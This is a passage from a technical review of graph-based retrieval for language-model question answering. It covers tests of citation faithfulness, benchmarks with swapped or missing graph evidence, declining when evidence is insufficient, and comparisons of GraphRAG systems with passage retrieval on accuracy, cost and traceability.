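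The cited entities were often not enough on their own. When the researchers removed everything else from the graph, the evidence-first agent fell from 80 to 28 percent and the visited-only agent from 72 to 24 percent. Both recovered to at least 60 percent when the researchers restored the other entities but blocked the passages attached to them. The names and connections of uncited entities therefore seem to have guided the agents.

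Part of the drop may come from the edit itself. The agents' citations named entities, and deleting an entity also deletes its edges. If an agent cites Paris and the euro but not France, keeping only the cited entities leaves two nodes with no path between them. The free agent lost just two questions in this condition, and the paper doesn't explain why it did so much better. Perhaps the stricter agents had trouble getting their citations accepted in a nearly empty graph.

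Each agent answered two or three fewer questions correctly when the entities it had visited but not cited were removed. These drops are too small to measure the effect.

The test had only 25 questions, so a score of 76 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 57 to 89 percent. The graph was also small, and the researchers used only one language model.

The paper's table of unedited scores appears to use two different question totals. The agents' scores fit a total of 25 questions, but the 56.7 percent for ordinary text retrieval fits 17 correct answers out of 30. On the 25 questions alone, text retrieval's score could be anywhere from 48 percent, if it answered all five excluded questions correctly, to 68 percent, if it missed them all. The table therefore can't show how far the agents were ahead of text retrieval.

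### Choosing a fair comparison

Random removal controls for the number of entities removed, but not for where they are in the graph. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much location matters. They took 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of supporting facts, removed up to 30 percent of the edges in different ways, and compared the answers of 13 systems with and without those edges.

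Removing the edges closest to the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points, while removing edges at random lowered it by 1.9 to 12.1 points. Removing edges around the question's entities, but not those touching the answer, lowered it by at most 4.2 points and sometimes raised it. One older neural network gained 24.1 points, probably because it had fewer irrelevant facts to choose from.

An agent's citations are likely to include the answer entity, while a random selection usually won't. Some of the gap between 36 and 84 percent in Terrenzi and colleagues' study may therefore be due more to how close the cited edges are to the answer than to their being cited. A stricter control would remove uncited edges that are as close to the answer as the cited ones.

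The effect of removing evidence also depends on the size of the graph. For four language models that read the facts directly, removing edges near the answer lowered scores by an average of 26.7 points on the smallest graphs and 7.4 on the largest, perhaps because larger graphs contain other paths to the answer. A small drop on a large graph is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores its citations.

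A tester also needs to know how often the model cites a passage without the edit. In one version of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited those passages in 79 to 90 percent of the edited runs, but the rate without planting was 100 percent because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited. The high rate in the edited runs is therefore not evidence that the model cites whatever shares its wording, since the planted words, if anything, made the citations less common.

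They point out another ambiguity in their main result. Once the planted words are in a passage, it contains part of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because of that instruction.

The prompt also has to stay the same. Canedo retracted an early finding that graphs made answers worse after discovering that the prompts differed. The prompt with the graph told the models to use only the supplied facts, while the prompt without it let them answer from memory. On questions that needed four steps, the score was 0.338 lower with the graph than without it. When both prompts contained the restriction, the score was 0.147 higher with the graph, although with only 12 such questions this could be chance.

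### When the graph contradicts the model's memory

Pham and colleagues built GRACE, published in November 2026, to change the evidence while keeping everything else about a question fixed. They ran existing queries against Wikidata to find each answer and the path that supports it, then made five versions of the graph. For the question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, the versions would look like this:

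| Version | Change to the graph | Response counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | Euro |
| Broken path | A needed edge, such as France's currency, is missing | Insufficient information |
| Similar distractors | (France, former currency, French franc) joins the graph | Euro |
| Well-connected distractors | Entities with many edges, such as Europe and the EU, join the graph | Euro |
| Swapped answer | The currency edge leads to the French franc | French franc |

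Of 6,046 candidate questions, 4,028 passed the checks for all five versions, giving 20,140 question-graph pairs. Each question has four answer options in a fixed order, including the real answer, the swapped answer and "Insufficient information to answer". If a model's choice changes between versions, the change in evidence must have caused it.

In one set of runs, the answering model chose correctly 60.9 percent of the time with the intact graph and 42.4 percent with the swapped answer. The model's memory usually agrees with the intact graph, so the 18.5-point gap roughly measures how much memory interferes when the two disagree.

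Pham and colleagues also tried to save work by having a small model decide from the question whether to use the graph. One version skipped the graph in 68 percent of runs. Accuracy with swapped answers fell from 42.4 to 32.7 percent, because the question alone doesn't show whether the graph will contradict what the language model had memorized.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tests a harder case, in which the model has to combine a changed fact in the prompt with facts it learned in training. Suppose we tell a model that Paris is now the capital of Switzerland and ask which currency the country uses. The model should apply the change and answer with the Swiss franc, which it has to recall from training. In the paper's experiments, models tended either to ignore the changed fact or to rely too heavily on the prompt. Simple fine-tuning didn't reliably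 fix either problem.

GRACE measures whether an answer is consistent with the evidence, not whether it is true, so it counts an answer that follows the swapped graph as correct. In a working system, a model that follows every edit to the graph will also follow false ones. Canedo found that models gave no sign of noticing a wrong subgraph, and recommends controlling who can write to the graph as carefully as who can write to the prompt.

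A model can look resistant to bad evidence because it remembers the answer. Canedo gave models the subgraph from an unrelated question and let them use their own knowledge. The models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. A model would have no memory of a company's private records, so a test on famous facts would make a system that uses those records look safer than it is.

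### Declining when the evidence is insufficient

Breaking a path in the graph tests whether a model can tell that something is missing. Pham and colleagues first tried to help the answering model by adding a relevance score for each fact to the prompt, without changing the facts. A small trained network computed the scores from the question and the whole graph.

They then added a gate, which uses another output of the network to estimate the probability that the graph as a whole supports an answer:

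response = "Insufficient information" if the estimate is below the threshold, and the answering model's choice otherwise

They set the threshold using 300 separate questions. These are the results for three of the five versions:

| What the answering model received | Intact | Broken path | Similar distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph | 62.76% | 55.41% | 62.14% |
| The graph with relevance scores | 69.02% | 47.39% | 66.63% |
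| The graph with relevance scores and the gate | 69.02% | 67.85% | 60.10% |

The scores helped with all four versions that support an answer, and most with the swapped one, where accuracy rose by 7.55 points. But they made the model worse at recognising a broken path. If France's currency is missing, (Paris, capital of, France) is still relevant to the question but not enough to answer it, and marking it as relevant may encourage the model to guess the currency.

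The gate more than made up for this loss, and average accuracy over the five versions rose from 57.17 percent with the plain graph to 62.78 percent. However, the system now declined to answer too often when the graph contained similar distractors. Accuracy on those graphs fell to 60.10 percent, about two points lower than with the plain graph.

The gain on broken paths may also be partly artificial. About 99 percent of the broken graphs contained the phrase "Unknown entity", which Pham and colleagues acknowledge as a possible cue. They trained the gate on pairs of intact and broken graphs, so it could have learned to detect the phrase rather than whether the path was complete. In a real graph, a missing fact usually leaves no placeholder, so anyone repeating this test should delete the whole edge and check that none remains.

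A system can also score high on broken paths by declining to answer too often. One retriever in the study, which finds connected subgraphs, scored 69.86 percent on broken paths but only 31.33 percent on intact ones. A developer has to look at both scores, because a system that always declined would get 100 percent on broken paths and zero on intact ones.

Real retrieval failures give results similar to those from artificial edits. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) retrieved subgraphs with G-Retriever's Steiner-tree method and asked Llama 4 Scout to choose answers from the nodes or reply "unknown". The subgraphs contained a correct answer for only 40 to 63 percent of the test questions from three collections.

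| Collection | Declined when no correct answer was in the subgraph | Declined when a correct answer was there |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 39.1% | 3.6% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 55.4% | 11.2% |
| PUGG, a Polish collection | 39.6% | 1.0% |

The model's behavior clearly changed when the answer was missing, but it still chose a wrong node for about half of the questions it should have declined. These figures are only a rough guide to how well it judges evidence, because a subgraph can contain the answer node without the facts that connect it to the question. The model should then decline, but the table would show that as a mistake.

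A more capable model won't necessarily be better at declining unanswerable questions. According to the subtitle of *AbstentionBench* (2025), reasoning models fail on such questions, although newer models may have improved. That benchmark uses a language model to decide whether a response counts as declining, since a model can decline in different words, such as "I can't say" or "the sources don't settle this". Fixed options like GRACE's make this judgment unnecessary, but they also tell the model that it can decline.

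A program can use logical rules to check whether the evidence is enough, instead of asking a model. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) uses Horn rules, which have the form "if these facts hold, then this one does too". For the running question, a rule might be that if Paris is the capital of a country, and that country has a certain currency, then that currency is the answer. The program applies its rules until they produce nothing new. If the answer is among the results, the evidence is sufficient. If (France, currency, Euro) is missing, the program can identify the currency of France as the fact to search for next.

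This method matched the judgments of a fast commercial model on three collections of multi-hop questions, without an extra model call. But its rules are monotone, meaning that adding facts never cancels a conclusion, so they can't handle conditions that depend on a fact being absent. The basic form of how-provenance has the same limitation.

### Running the tests on a working system

Results from someone else's graph and model are a poor guide to a different system. Developers can run the same tests on their own questions:

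1. Run each question several times without edits, to learn how often the answer changes by itself.
2. Delete the cited edges, including duplicates and reversed copies. Compare the result with deleting the same number of uncited edges at a similar distance from the answer.
3. Swap the answer in every edge that states it for another entity of the same type, and see whether the response follows.
4. Keep only the cited edges. For an agent, also try deleting only what it visited and didn't cite.

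The prompt, model and settings should stay the same across all runs. If the system also gives the model a vector computed from the graph, as G-Retriever does, the developer has to recompute the vector after each edit. Reporting separately on questions the model can answer without the graph helps, because the model can answer these from memory and so hide the effect of an edit. With 400 questions, a score near 76 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 16 for 25 questions.

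Running these tests on an agent requires a log of every query, everything the graph returned, and the final citations. If Terrenzi and colleagues had saved only the citations, they couldn't have identified the ten or so other entities that the free agent visited for each question.

Researchers can also detect answers from memory by checking the agent's search log, without editing the evidence. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer "reached" if it appears in anything the graph returned, and "supported" if the returned triples are enough to derive it. On GTSQA, the agent Plan-on-Graph answered 39.33 percent of questions correctly, but its searches reached the correct answer for only 35.70 percent of questions. At least 9.2 percent of its correct answers therefore came from somewhere else, most likely the model's memory. The true share could be higher, because the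 agent may have reached some correct answers and then failed to give them.

Another agent, KG-R1, learned from rewards based on the final answer. It answered 47.73 percent of questions correctly but retrieved only 54.05 percent of the triples needed to answer them. Sun and colleagues trained a similar agent with an extra reward the first time it retrieved each needed triple. It retrieved 58.64 percent of the needed triples and answered 50.52 percent of questions correctly. When the researchers also rewarded repeat retrievals, the share of queries that fetched needed triples the agent already had rose from 8.6 to 29.4 percent.

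An agent may retrieve all the triples it needs and still ignore them when it answers, so developers should run the deletion and swap tests as well as inspect the log. Readers usually can't do either, because they see only the answer and its citations. They depend on the developer to publish the results, including how many questions the tests covered and how often answers changed when nobody had edited the graph.

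## How subgraph retrieval compares with retrieving text passages

Comparisons of subgraph retrieval with passage retrieval cover two situations. In the first, the data is already a graph, such as a database of genes and drugs, and its records have to be written out as text for passage retrieval. In the second, the data is a set of documents, and a program has to extract a graph from them for subgraph retrieval, while passage retrieval uses the original wording. Extraction errors matter only in the second situation, so a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

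Researchers use the name GraphRAG for systems that give the model very different material. Microsoft GraphRAG divides an extracted graph into communities (groups of closely connected nodes) and has a language model summarize each one. Its global search gives the answering model only summaries of large communities. Its local search gives the model entities, relations and generated descriptions related to the question, plus summaries of smaller communities. HippoRAG2 uses its graph to choose passages, then gives the model their original text. Community summaries have no edges to cite, so the performance of global search is weak evidence about how well subgraphs work.

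### Questions over an existing graph

In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) compared nine designs on STaRK-Prime, a medical collection of about 129,000 entities and 8.1 million relations. Each entity, such as a gene or disease, also has a text description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, answered human-written questions and listed the entities that answered each one.

| What the model could use | First entity listed was correct |
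|---|---|
| Text descriptions | 61.5% |
| Text descriptions with each entity's relations added | 69.7% |
| Subgraphs only | 13.8% |
| Text descriptions and subgraphs | 64.2% |
| Text descriptions and a graph extracted from them | 56.0% |
| Agent that searches text descriptions | 68.8% |
| Agent that searches text descriptions and the graph | 60.6% |

The best design added each entity's immediate neighbours to its description, grouped by relation, and searched the result like any other text instead of searching the graph. The facts in the graph were useful, but following edges was not the best way to find them. These percentages are consistent with a test of 109 questions, so the best design's lead over text with subgraphs is only six questions and could be chance. Subgraphs alone gave only 15 correct answers, which is clearly too few to be chance.

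The retriever's simplicity partly explains that failure. It took entity names from the question, followed edges for up to two steps and kept at most 100 paths. The graph has about 63 relations for every entity, so two steps can produce thousands of paths, and the paper describes no step that ranks them by relevance. The Steiner-tree method or SubgraphRAG might do much better. Many questions also describe an entity by its properties instead of naming it, so the retriever has no good entity to start from.

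Retrieving more didn't improve the answers. In a version with a more compact format, Chen and colleagues raised the limits from 100 to 500 paths and from 5 to 20 starting entities. Retrieval then found 83.5 percent of the correct entities, up from 77.5 percent, but the share of questions with a correct first answer fell from 63.3 to 60.6 percent. The prompt grew from 23,000 to 54,300 tokens. With the larger limits, the model named only 47.9 percent of the correct entities, and the ones it missed tended to appear later in the prompt. Canedo saw no such effect with up to 200 triples, but those prompts were far shorter.

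Adding neighbours to a description covers only one step, so it may not suit questions that need a chain of three or four facts. The tests on Freebase and Wikidata in earlier sections include many such questions, but they compare graph retrievers mainly with each other. It is still unclear whether a good subgraph retriever would beat a text version of the same graph on long chains.

### Single facts and linked facts in documents

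In *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025, revised March 2026), Han, Shomer and colleagues ran several systems on the same documents. They split the text into passages of about 256 tokens, used GPT-4o-mini to build the graphs, and gave whatever each system retrieved to Llama 3.1 8B. Most questions in Natural Questions need one fact, while those in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG need several. The scores are F1 for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and accuracy for MultiHop-RAG.

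| System | What the model receives | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | Passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Graph search, triples only | Triples | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Graph search, triples with text | Triples and their source passages | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | Entities, relations, descriptions and summaries | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
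| Microsoft GraphRAG, global | Community summaries | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG2 | Passages chosen with a graph | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

Passage retrieval did best on questions about single facts, while HippoRAG2 led by about three points on both multi-hop collections. Retrieving triples alone, the closest match to subgraph retrieval, did worst in every test. The retriever was basic, as in Chen and colleagues' study, so a trained one would probably do better, but it still couldn't find the many answers that were missing from the graph.

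Han and colleagues also used MultiHop-RAG to test how much of a graph's advantage other methods can match. Some of its questions ask about the order of events. Others have no answer in the documents, so the model should reply that it has insufficient information. The researchers gave passage retrieval as many tokens as Microsoft GraphRAG used. They also tried repeated retrieval and reranking, in which another model rereads the 20 best matches and keeps ten.

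| System | Order of events | No answer available | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | 30.7% | 96.0% | 67.0% |
| With as many tokens as Microsoft GraphRAG | 36.7% | 89.0% | 69.3% |
| With reranking | 49.6% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| With repeated retrieval | 53.0% | 71.8% | 69.8% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 50.6% | 80.1% | 69.0% |
| HippoRAG2 | 49.9% | 85.7% | 70.3% |
| HippoRAG2 with reranking | 54.0% | 82.4% | 72.3% |

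With repeated retrieval, ordinary passages gave better results than Microsoft GraphRAG on questions about the order of events, and they were also slightly ahead overall when both systems used the same number of tokens. HippoRAG2 kept a lead of about two points over passage retrieval when both used reranking. A developer should therefore compare a graph with passage retrieval that already includes these improvements, which need fewer resources than a graph. Comparing it with basic passage retrieval makes the graph look more useful than it is.

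Every method that did better on questions about the order of events did worse on questions with no answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from answering more often, which is a bad tradeoff for someone who needs a reliable "insufficient evidence" response.

A better graph can widen GraphRAG's lead over passage retrieval. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers, Microsoft GraphRAG scored 71.2 percent with a graph built by GPT-4o-mini and 75.1 percent with one built by GPT-4o. Passages with as many tokens as the GPT-4o-mini version scored 71.0 percent. However, correct refusals fell from 88.7 to 81.1 percent with the GPT-4o graph. Graphs built by current models might score higher still.

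### Reasoning and summaries

*When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GraphRAG-Bench, a benchmark that separates questions by difficulty. It uses old novels, whose facts are loosely organised, and medical guidelines, which are tightly structured. The table shows accuracy for three systems when GPT-4o-mini writes the answers and retrieved passages are reranked.

| Task | Novels: passages | Novels: HippoRAG2 | Novels: Microsoft GraphRAG | Medicine: passages | Medicine: HippoRAG2 | Medicine: Microsoft GraphRAG |
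|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Summarising | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Creative writing | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that graphs have a clear advantage on complex tasks holds for the novels but not for medicine. There, HippoRAG2 beat passage retrieval by only 3.4 points on reasoning and did worse on summaries, while Microsoft GraphRAG did worse on every task. The choice of graph system affected scores more than whether a system used a graph.

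The summary scores also depend on what is being graded. On the novels, HippoRAG2's summaries agreed better with the expected answers than summaries written from passages did, but they covered less of the relevant evidence (70.8 percent, compared with 83.6 percent).

Han and colleagues found that passages generally worked better than community summaries for summarising particular events or people. They measured ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of consecutive words that a system's summary shares with one written by a person. On a collection of stories, passages scored 9.8, Microsoft GraphRAG's local search 8.5, triples alone 6.6 and global search 5.5. ROUGE-2 favours systems that supply the original wording, because people who summarise a text tend to reuse its words.

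Microsoft designed global search for a different task, summarising the themes of a whole collection, and its developers reported that it beat passage retrieval at this. They had a language model choose the better of two summaries. When Han and colleagues repeated this kind of test, reversing the order of the summaries sometimes reversed the model's choice. The model more consistently preferred passage retrieval for completeness and global search for variety. That makes global search reasonable for a first overview of a large collection, but risky for exact questions. On MultiHop-RAG, it correctly declined to answer only 19.3 percent of the questions that had no answer, compared with 96.0 percent for passage retrieval.

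### How a graph loses information or adds noise

The simplest reason subgraph retrieval can do worse than passage retrieval is that the graph may not contain the answer. Han and colleagues' extracted graphs contained about 66 percent of the answer entities for both HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Passage retrieval can still find the other third, because they are in the text.

A fact can also enter the graph without the connections that make it useful. *Benchmarking KG-based RAG Systems*, by Ongris, Darari and colleagues, tested several systems on European and Indonesian laws. One Indonesian regulation sets a tax rate for each income bracket. The extracted graph contained the income thresholds and the rates, joined by edges such as "up to" and "subject to tax rate", but nothing linked each bracket to its rate. On questions about this regulation, the system scored 0.51 out of 1 with the graph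 alone and 0.90 with the original text added. A tax bracket involves a lower limit, an upper limit and a rate, so it needs an artificial node like the one Freebase uses for marriages.

Across all six laws, the graph alone averaged 0.57, passages 0.82, and the graph with text 0.85. The small gain over passages suggests that the combined score came mostly from the text.

Following edges also brings in irrelevant material. On reasoning questions about the novels in GraphRAG-Bench, the original HippoRAG retrieved 87.9 percent of the needed evidence, compared with 64.5 percent for passage retrieval. But its answers were less accurate (38.5 percent compared with 42.9 percent), possibly because the material it retrieved was less relevant on average.

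### Building time, delay and tokens

Han and colleagues measured the time and storage that each system needed for MultiHop-RAG:

| System | Time to build | Time to retrieve for all questions | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | 135 seconds | 1,724 seconds | 127 MB |
| Graph search for triples | 7,702 seconds | 14,434 seconds | 117 MB |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 5,560 seconds | 1,249 seconds | 165 MB |

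Building the graph for triples took 57 times as long as preparing the passages. Retrieving triples was slow because the system called a language model to expand the list of entities and then followed edges in several steps. SeedER averaged 67 milliseconds on other data, so graph retrieval doesn't have to be slow. Microsoft GraphRAG retrieved faster than passage retrieval, but it would have to run about 11 question sets of this size before the time saved made up for the extra building time, and the answering model takes longer to process its longer prompts.

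Ongris and colleagues found a smaller difference in a test on a single European directive. Preparing passages took 5.9 seconds and answering a question took 1.8 seconds on average. Their combination of graph and text took 103 seconds to build and 3.1 seconds to answer a question. LightRAG, another graph system, scored slightly higher when it also searched passages, but it took 397 seconds to build and 9.3 seconds per question.

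Prompt length varies even more. On the novels in GraphRAG-Bench, prompts averaged 879 tokens with passage retrieval, 1,008 with HippoRAG2 and 38,707 with Microsoft GraphRAG's local search. The figure for global search is uncertain because the paper's table lists 331,375 tokens, while its text gives a maximum of about 40,000. Agents can use even more on a large graph. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent used 237,000 tokens per question with text search alone and 466,000 with graph search added. Removing repeated material and compressing the triples reduced the latter to 352,000.

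Documents that change often also create more work for a graph system. A passage system can replace the passages from a revised document, while a graph system has to extract and merge the facts again. If it uses community summaries, it also has to rewrite the ones affected.

### Checking a passage and checking an edge

A text passage keeps qualifiers that a triple may drop. But to answer the running question from two passages, a reader has to notice that France connects them. In a subgraph, two edges that meet at France make the connection explicit, although either edge may represent its source inaccurately.

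In one of Han and colleagues' examples from HotpotQA, the question asks which British jet-powered medium bomber was used in the South West Pacific in the Second World War. One retrieved triple states that No. 12 Squadron fought there, and another that No. 2 Squadron had English Electric Canberra jets. The model answered "English Electric Canberra jets", which matches the expected answer. A reader can see that the triples concern two different squadrons and don't support that answer.

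Microsoft GraphRAG gave the same answer, based on a generated description in which the aircraft itself saw action there. The fluent wording hid the faulty connection. The description also dates the aircraft to the 1950s, so the expected answer can't be right. Passage retrieval returned "Insufficient Information", which the benchmark counted as wrong even though it was the only defensible answer of the three.

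In *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) classified systems by how precisely a reader can trace an answer to its source. They built a collection of 50 papers and 70 questions from researchers in the field.

| Where a reader can trace the answer | Systems |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | A language model without retrieval |
| A cluster of documents | Microsoft GraphRAG's global search |
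| Several paragraphs | Microsoft GraphRAG's local search, LightRAG |
| A single paragraph | Passage retrieval, such as the system PaperQA |

Graph systems rank below passage retrieval because a node can combine material from many papers. If an answer cites the node for the gene APOE, the reader may have to search dozens of paragraphs. This limit comes from attaching sources to entities. A graph that stores an exact source location for each triple, as GraphRAGProv does, can lead the reader to one sentence.

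The classification is based on how the systems are designed, not on a count of correct citations. In Xu and colleagues' interface, a language model takes the finished answer and picks out the parts of the retrieved material that the answer seems to use. Citations added this way are open to the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues described.

### A direct comparison of citations

Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026), in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, measured whether answers cited the right items, scoring the citations by F1 from 0 to 1. They used 1,132 aircraft software requirements, linked where one derives from or satisfies another, and 200 questions from MuSiQue, with links between Wikipedia paragraphs. Their graph system finds eight items by similarity, then follows links from them for up to two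 steps. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers.

| Questions | Passage retrieval | Following links |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, one step | 0.757 | 0.751 |
| Requirements, two steps | 0.712 | 0.720 |
| Requirements, three or more steps | 0.089 | 0.172 |
| Wikipedia, two steps | 0.742 | 0.841 |
| Wikipedia, three steps | 0.415 | 0.632 |
| Wikipedia, four steps | 0.277 | 0.463 |

Following links helped on all the Wikipedia questions and on the longest requirements questions. Both methods did poorly on the longest requirements questions, where an agent that could follow links did somewhat better, scoring 0.219.

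The Wikipedia result probably overstates the graph's advantage. Akarsu and colleagues linked only the paragraphs that supported an answer, so the links revealed which paragraphs were evidence. Adding links between irrelevant paragraphs lowered the scores by 0.02 to 0.09, but graph retrieval still scored higher than passage retrieval. Even then, the correct paragraphs remained linked to each other, which might not be the case in a real graph. The model also received up to 15 items from the graph but only five from passage retrieval, so it had more chances to find the right ones.

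Earlier disagreements about graphs and citations may come partly from what researchers count as a citation. On the requirements, the graph system retrieved an average of 14.9 items per question, of which 12 percent were correct. The model cited only 4.9 of them, and 48 percent of those were correct. *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences* (Akarsu and Özdemir, 2026), an overlapping paper by two of the same researchers, counted every retrieved item as cited. By that measure, the graph system scored 0.224 on one-step questions and passage retrieval scored 0.454, whereas the later paper found a tie. The two papers also describe the data differently, one as synthetic and the other as real requirements that a model had anonymised.

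Scores from a language model judge are less reliable than these counts. When Akarsu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 300 answers again eleven weeks later, it gave the same verdict only 56 percent of the time.

In all these tests, the model cited pieces of text. The results show that a graph can help a model cite the right text, but not that people check a cited edge more accurately than a cited passage.

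### Using the graph to find passages

A hybrid system can search the graph for connections and cite the original text. A wrong edge may then bring in an irrelevant passage, which the reader can recognise by reading it, whereas an answer that cites the edge itself gives the reader false evidence. A missing edge can still keep the search from finding a relevant passage, so many hybrids also search the text directly.

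*Enhancing RAG with Knowledge Graphs* (Kore and Krishnan, 2026), a report from the Vector Institute in Canada, describes a simple version. The program finds the entities most similar to the question, explores the graph around them, and ranks passages by how many of these entities they contain and how similar the entities are to the question. The model receives the top five passages and the part of the graph that led to them.

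This could fix the failure in the first section, where the passage connecting France to the euro ranked last. Suppose the search starts with Paris and the euro and reaches France through the graph. If only entities count as votes, the Paris passage gets two, for Paris and France, and the passage about French industry gets two, for France and the euro. The general passage about the euro gets one, so the two passages that answer the question now rank highest.

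In the Vector Institute test, the program answered 100 numerical questions about technology companies' quarterly reports. When it used GPT-4o, its accuracy rose from 40 percent with ordinary passage retrieval to 55 percent with the graph. The graph seldom captured the figures, so the researchers used it to find passages rather than to answer questions directly from its edges.

Quarterly reports are difficult for ordinary retrieval because, as *Beyond Vector Search* points out, similar documents use nearly identical language and differ mainly in their subject. To address this, Kore and Krishnan added the report's title to each entity before embedding it, as in "Gross Margin Percentage - 2023 Q3 AAPL". For ordinary retrieval, they added the title to the passage but left it out of the embedding. The graph system could therefore search by company and quarter, which the passage system mostly could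 not do. Some of the graph system's 15-point gain may come from the titles, so a developer could try embedding them with the passages before building a graph.

The graph in a hybrid doesn't need extracted facts. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026) built a graph from the sections, paragraphs and links of Wikipedia articles. An agent running on GPT-5.4 answered 510 difficult questions, either with similarity search alone or with added tools for following links and reading sections.

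| Result | Similarity search | With graph tools | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 11% | 28% | 34% |
| Contained an error | 16% | 37% | 59% |
| Median tokens | 41,694 | 45,695 | 1,108 |

The graph tools more than doubled both the correct answers and the answers with errors, because the agent declined far less often. Of the questions it attempted, it got about 41 percent fully correct with similarity search and 43 percent with the graph tools. The reduction in errors is relative to the model without retrieval, whose many correct answers probably came from memorising Wikipedia. Wedge and colleagues also let only the agent with graph tools read whole sections and articles, so the gain may come as much from reading longer text as from following links.

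A simpler hybrid gives the model the results of both searches. *HybridRAG* (2024) did this with earnings call transcripts, and the combination outperformed either search alone. In Han and colleagues' test on MultiHop-RAG, combining passages with Microsoft GraphRAG's local search raised accuracy with Llama 3.1 70B from 71.2 to 77.6 percent. But the model correctly declined only 59.5 percent of unanswerable questions, down from 88.7 percent. With the smaller 8B model, overall accuracy fell slightly. Adding evidence can make a model more confident than the evidence warrants, so a hybrid needs its own test of when to decline.

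### Choosing a method

The case for using passages to answer questions about single facts is fairly strong because separate studies agree. The advice on existing graphs is based on one small comparison and on how easily a reader can trace a record. For every row in the table, the developer should test the choice on real questions, including some with no answer.

| Data | Type of question | Checking required | Reasonable first choice |
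|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | One fact | A reader opens the source | Passage retrieval with reranking |
| Documents | Several linked facts | A reader opens each source | Repeated passage retrieval, then a graph that finds passages if links are still missing |
| Documents | Several linked facts | An auditor checks every step | A graph with an exact source location for each triple, citing both edge and sentence |
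| Documents | Summary of particular events | A reader checks details | Passage retrieval |
| Documents | Themes of a whole collection | Light checking of an overview | Community summaries, with passages for any detail that matters |
| Existing graph with text descriptions | One fact or one relation | A reader opens the record | Text search with each entity's relations added |
| Existing graph or database | Several linked facts | An auditor checks every step | Subgraph retrieval, or a database query if the question translates cleanly, citing edges and record identifiers |
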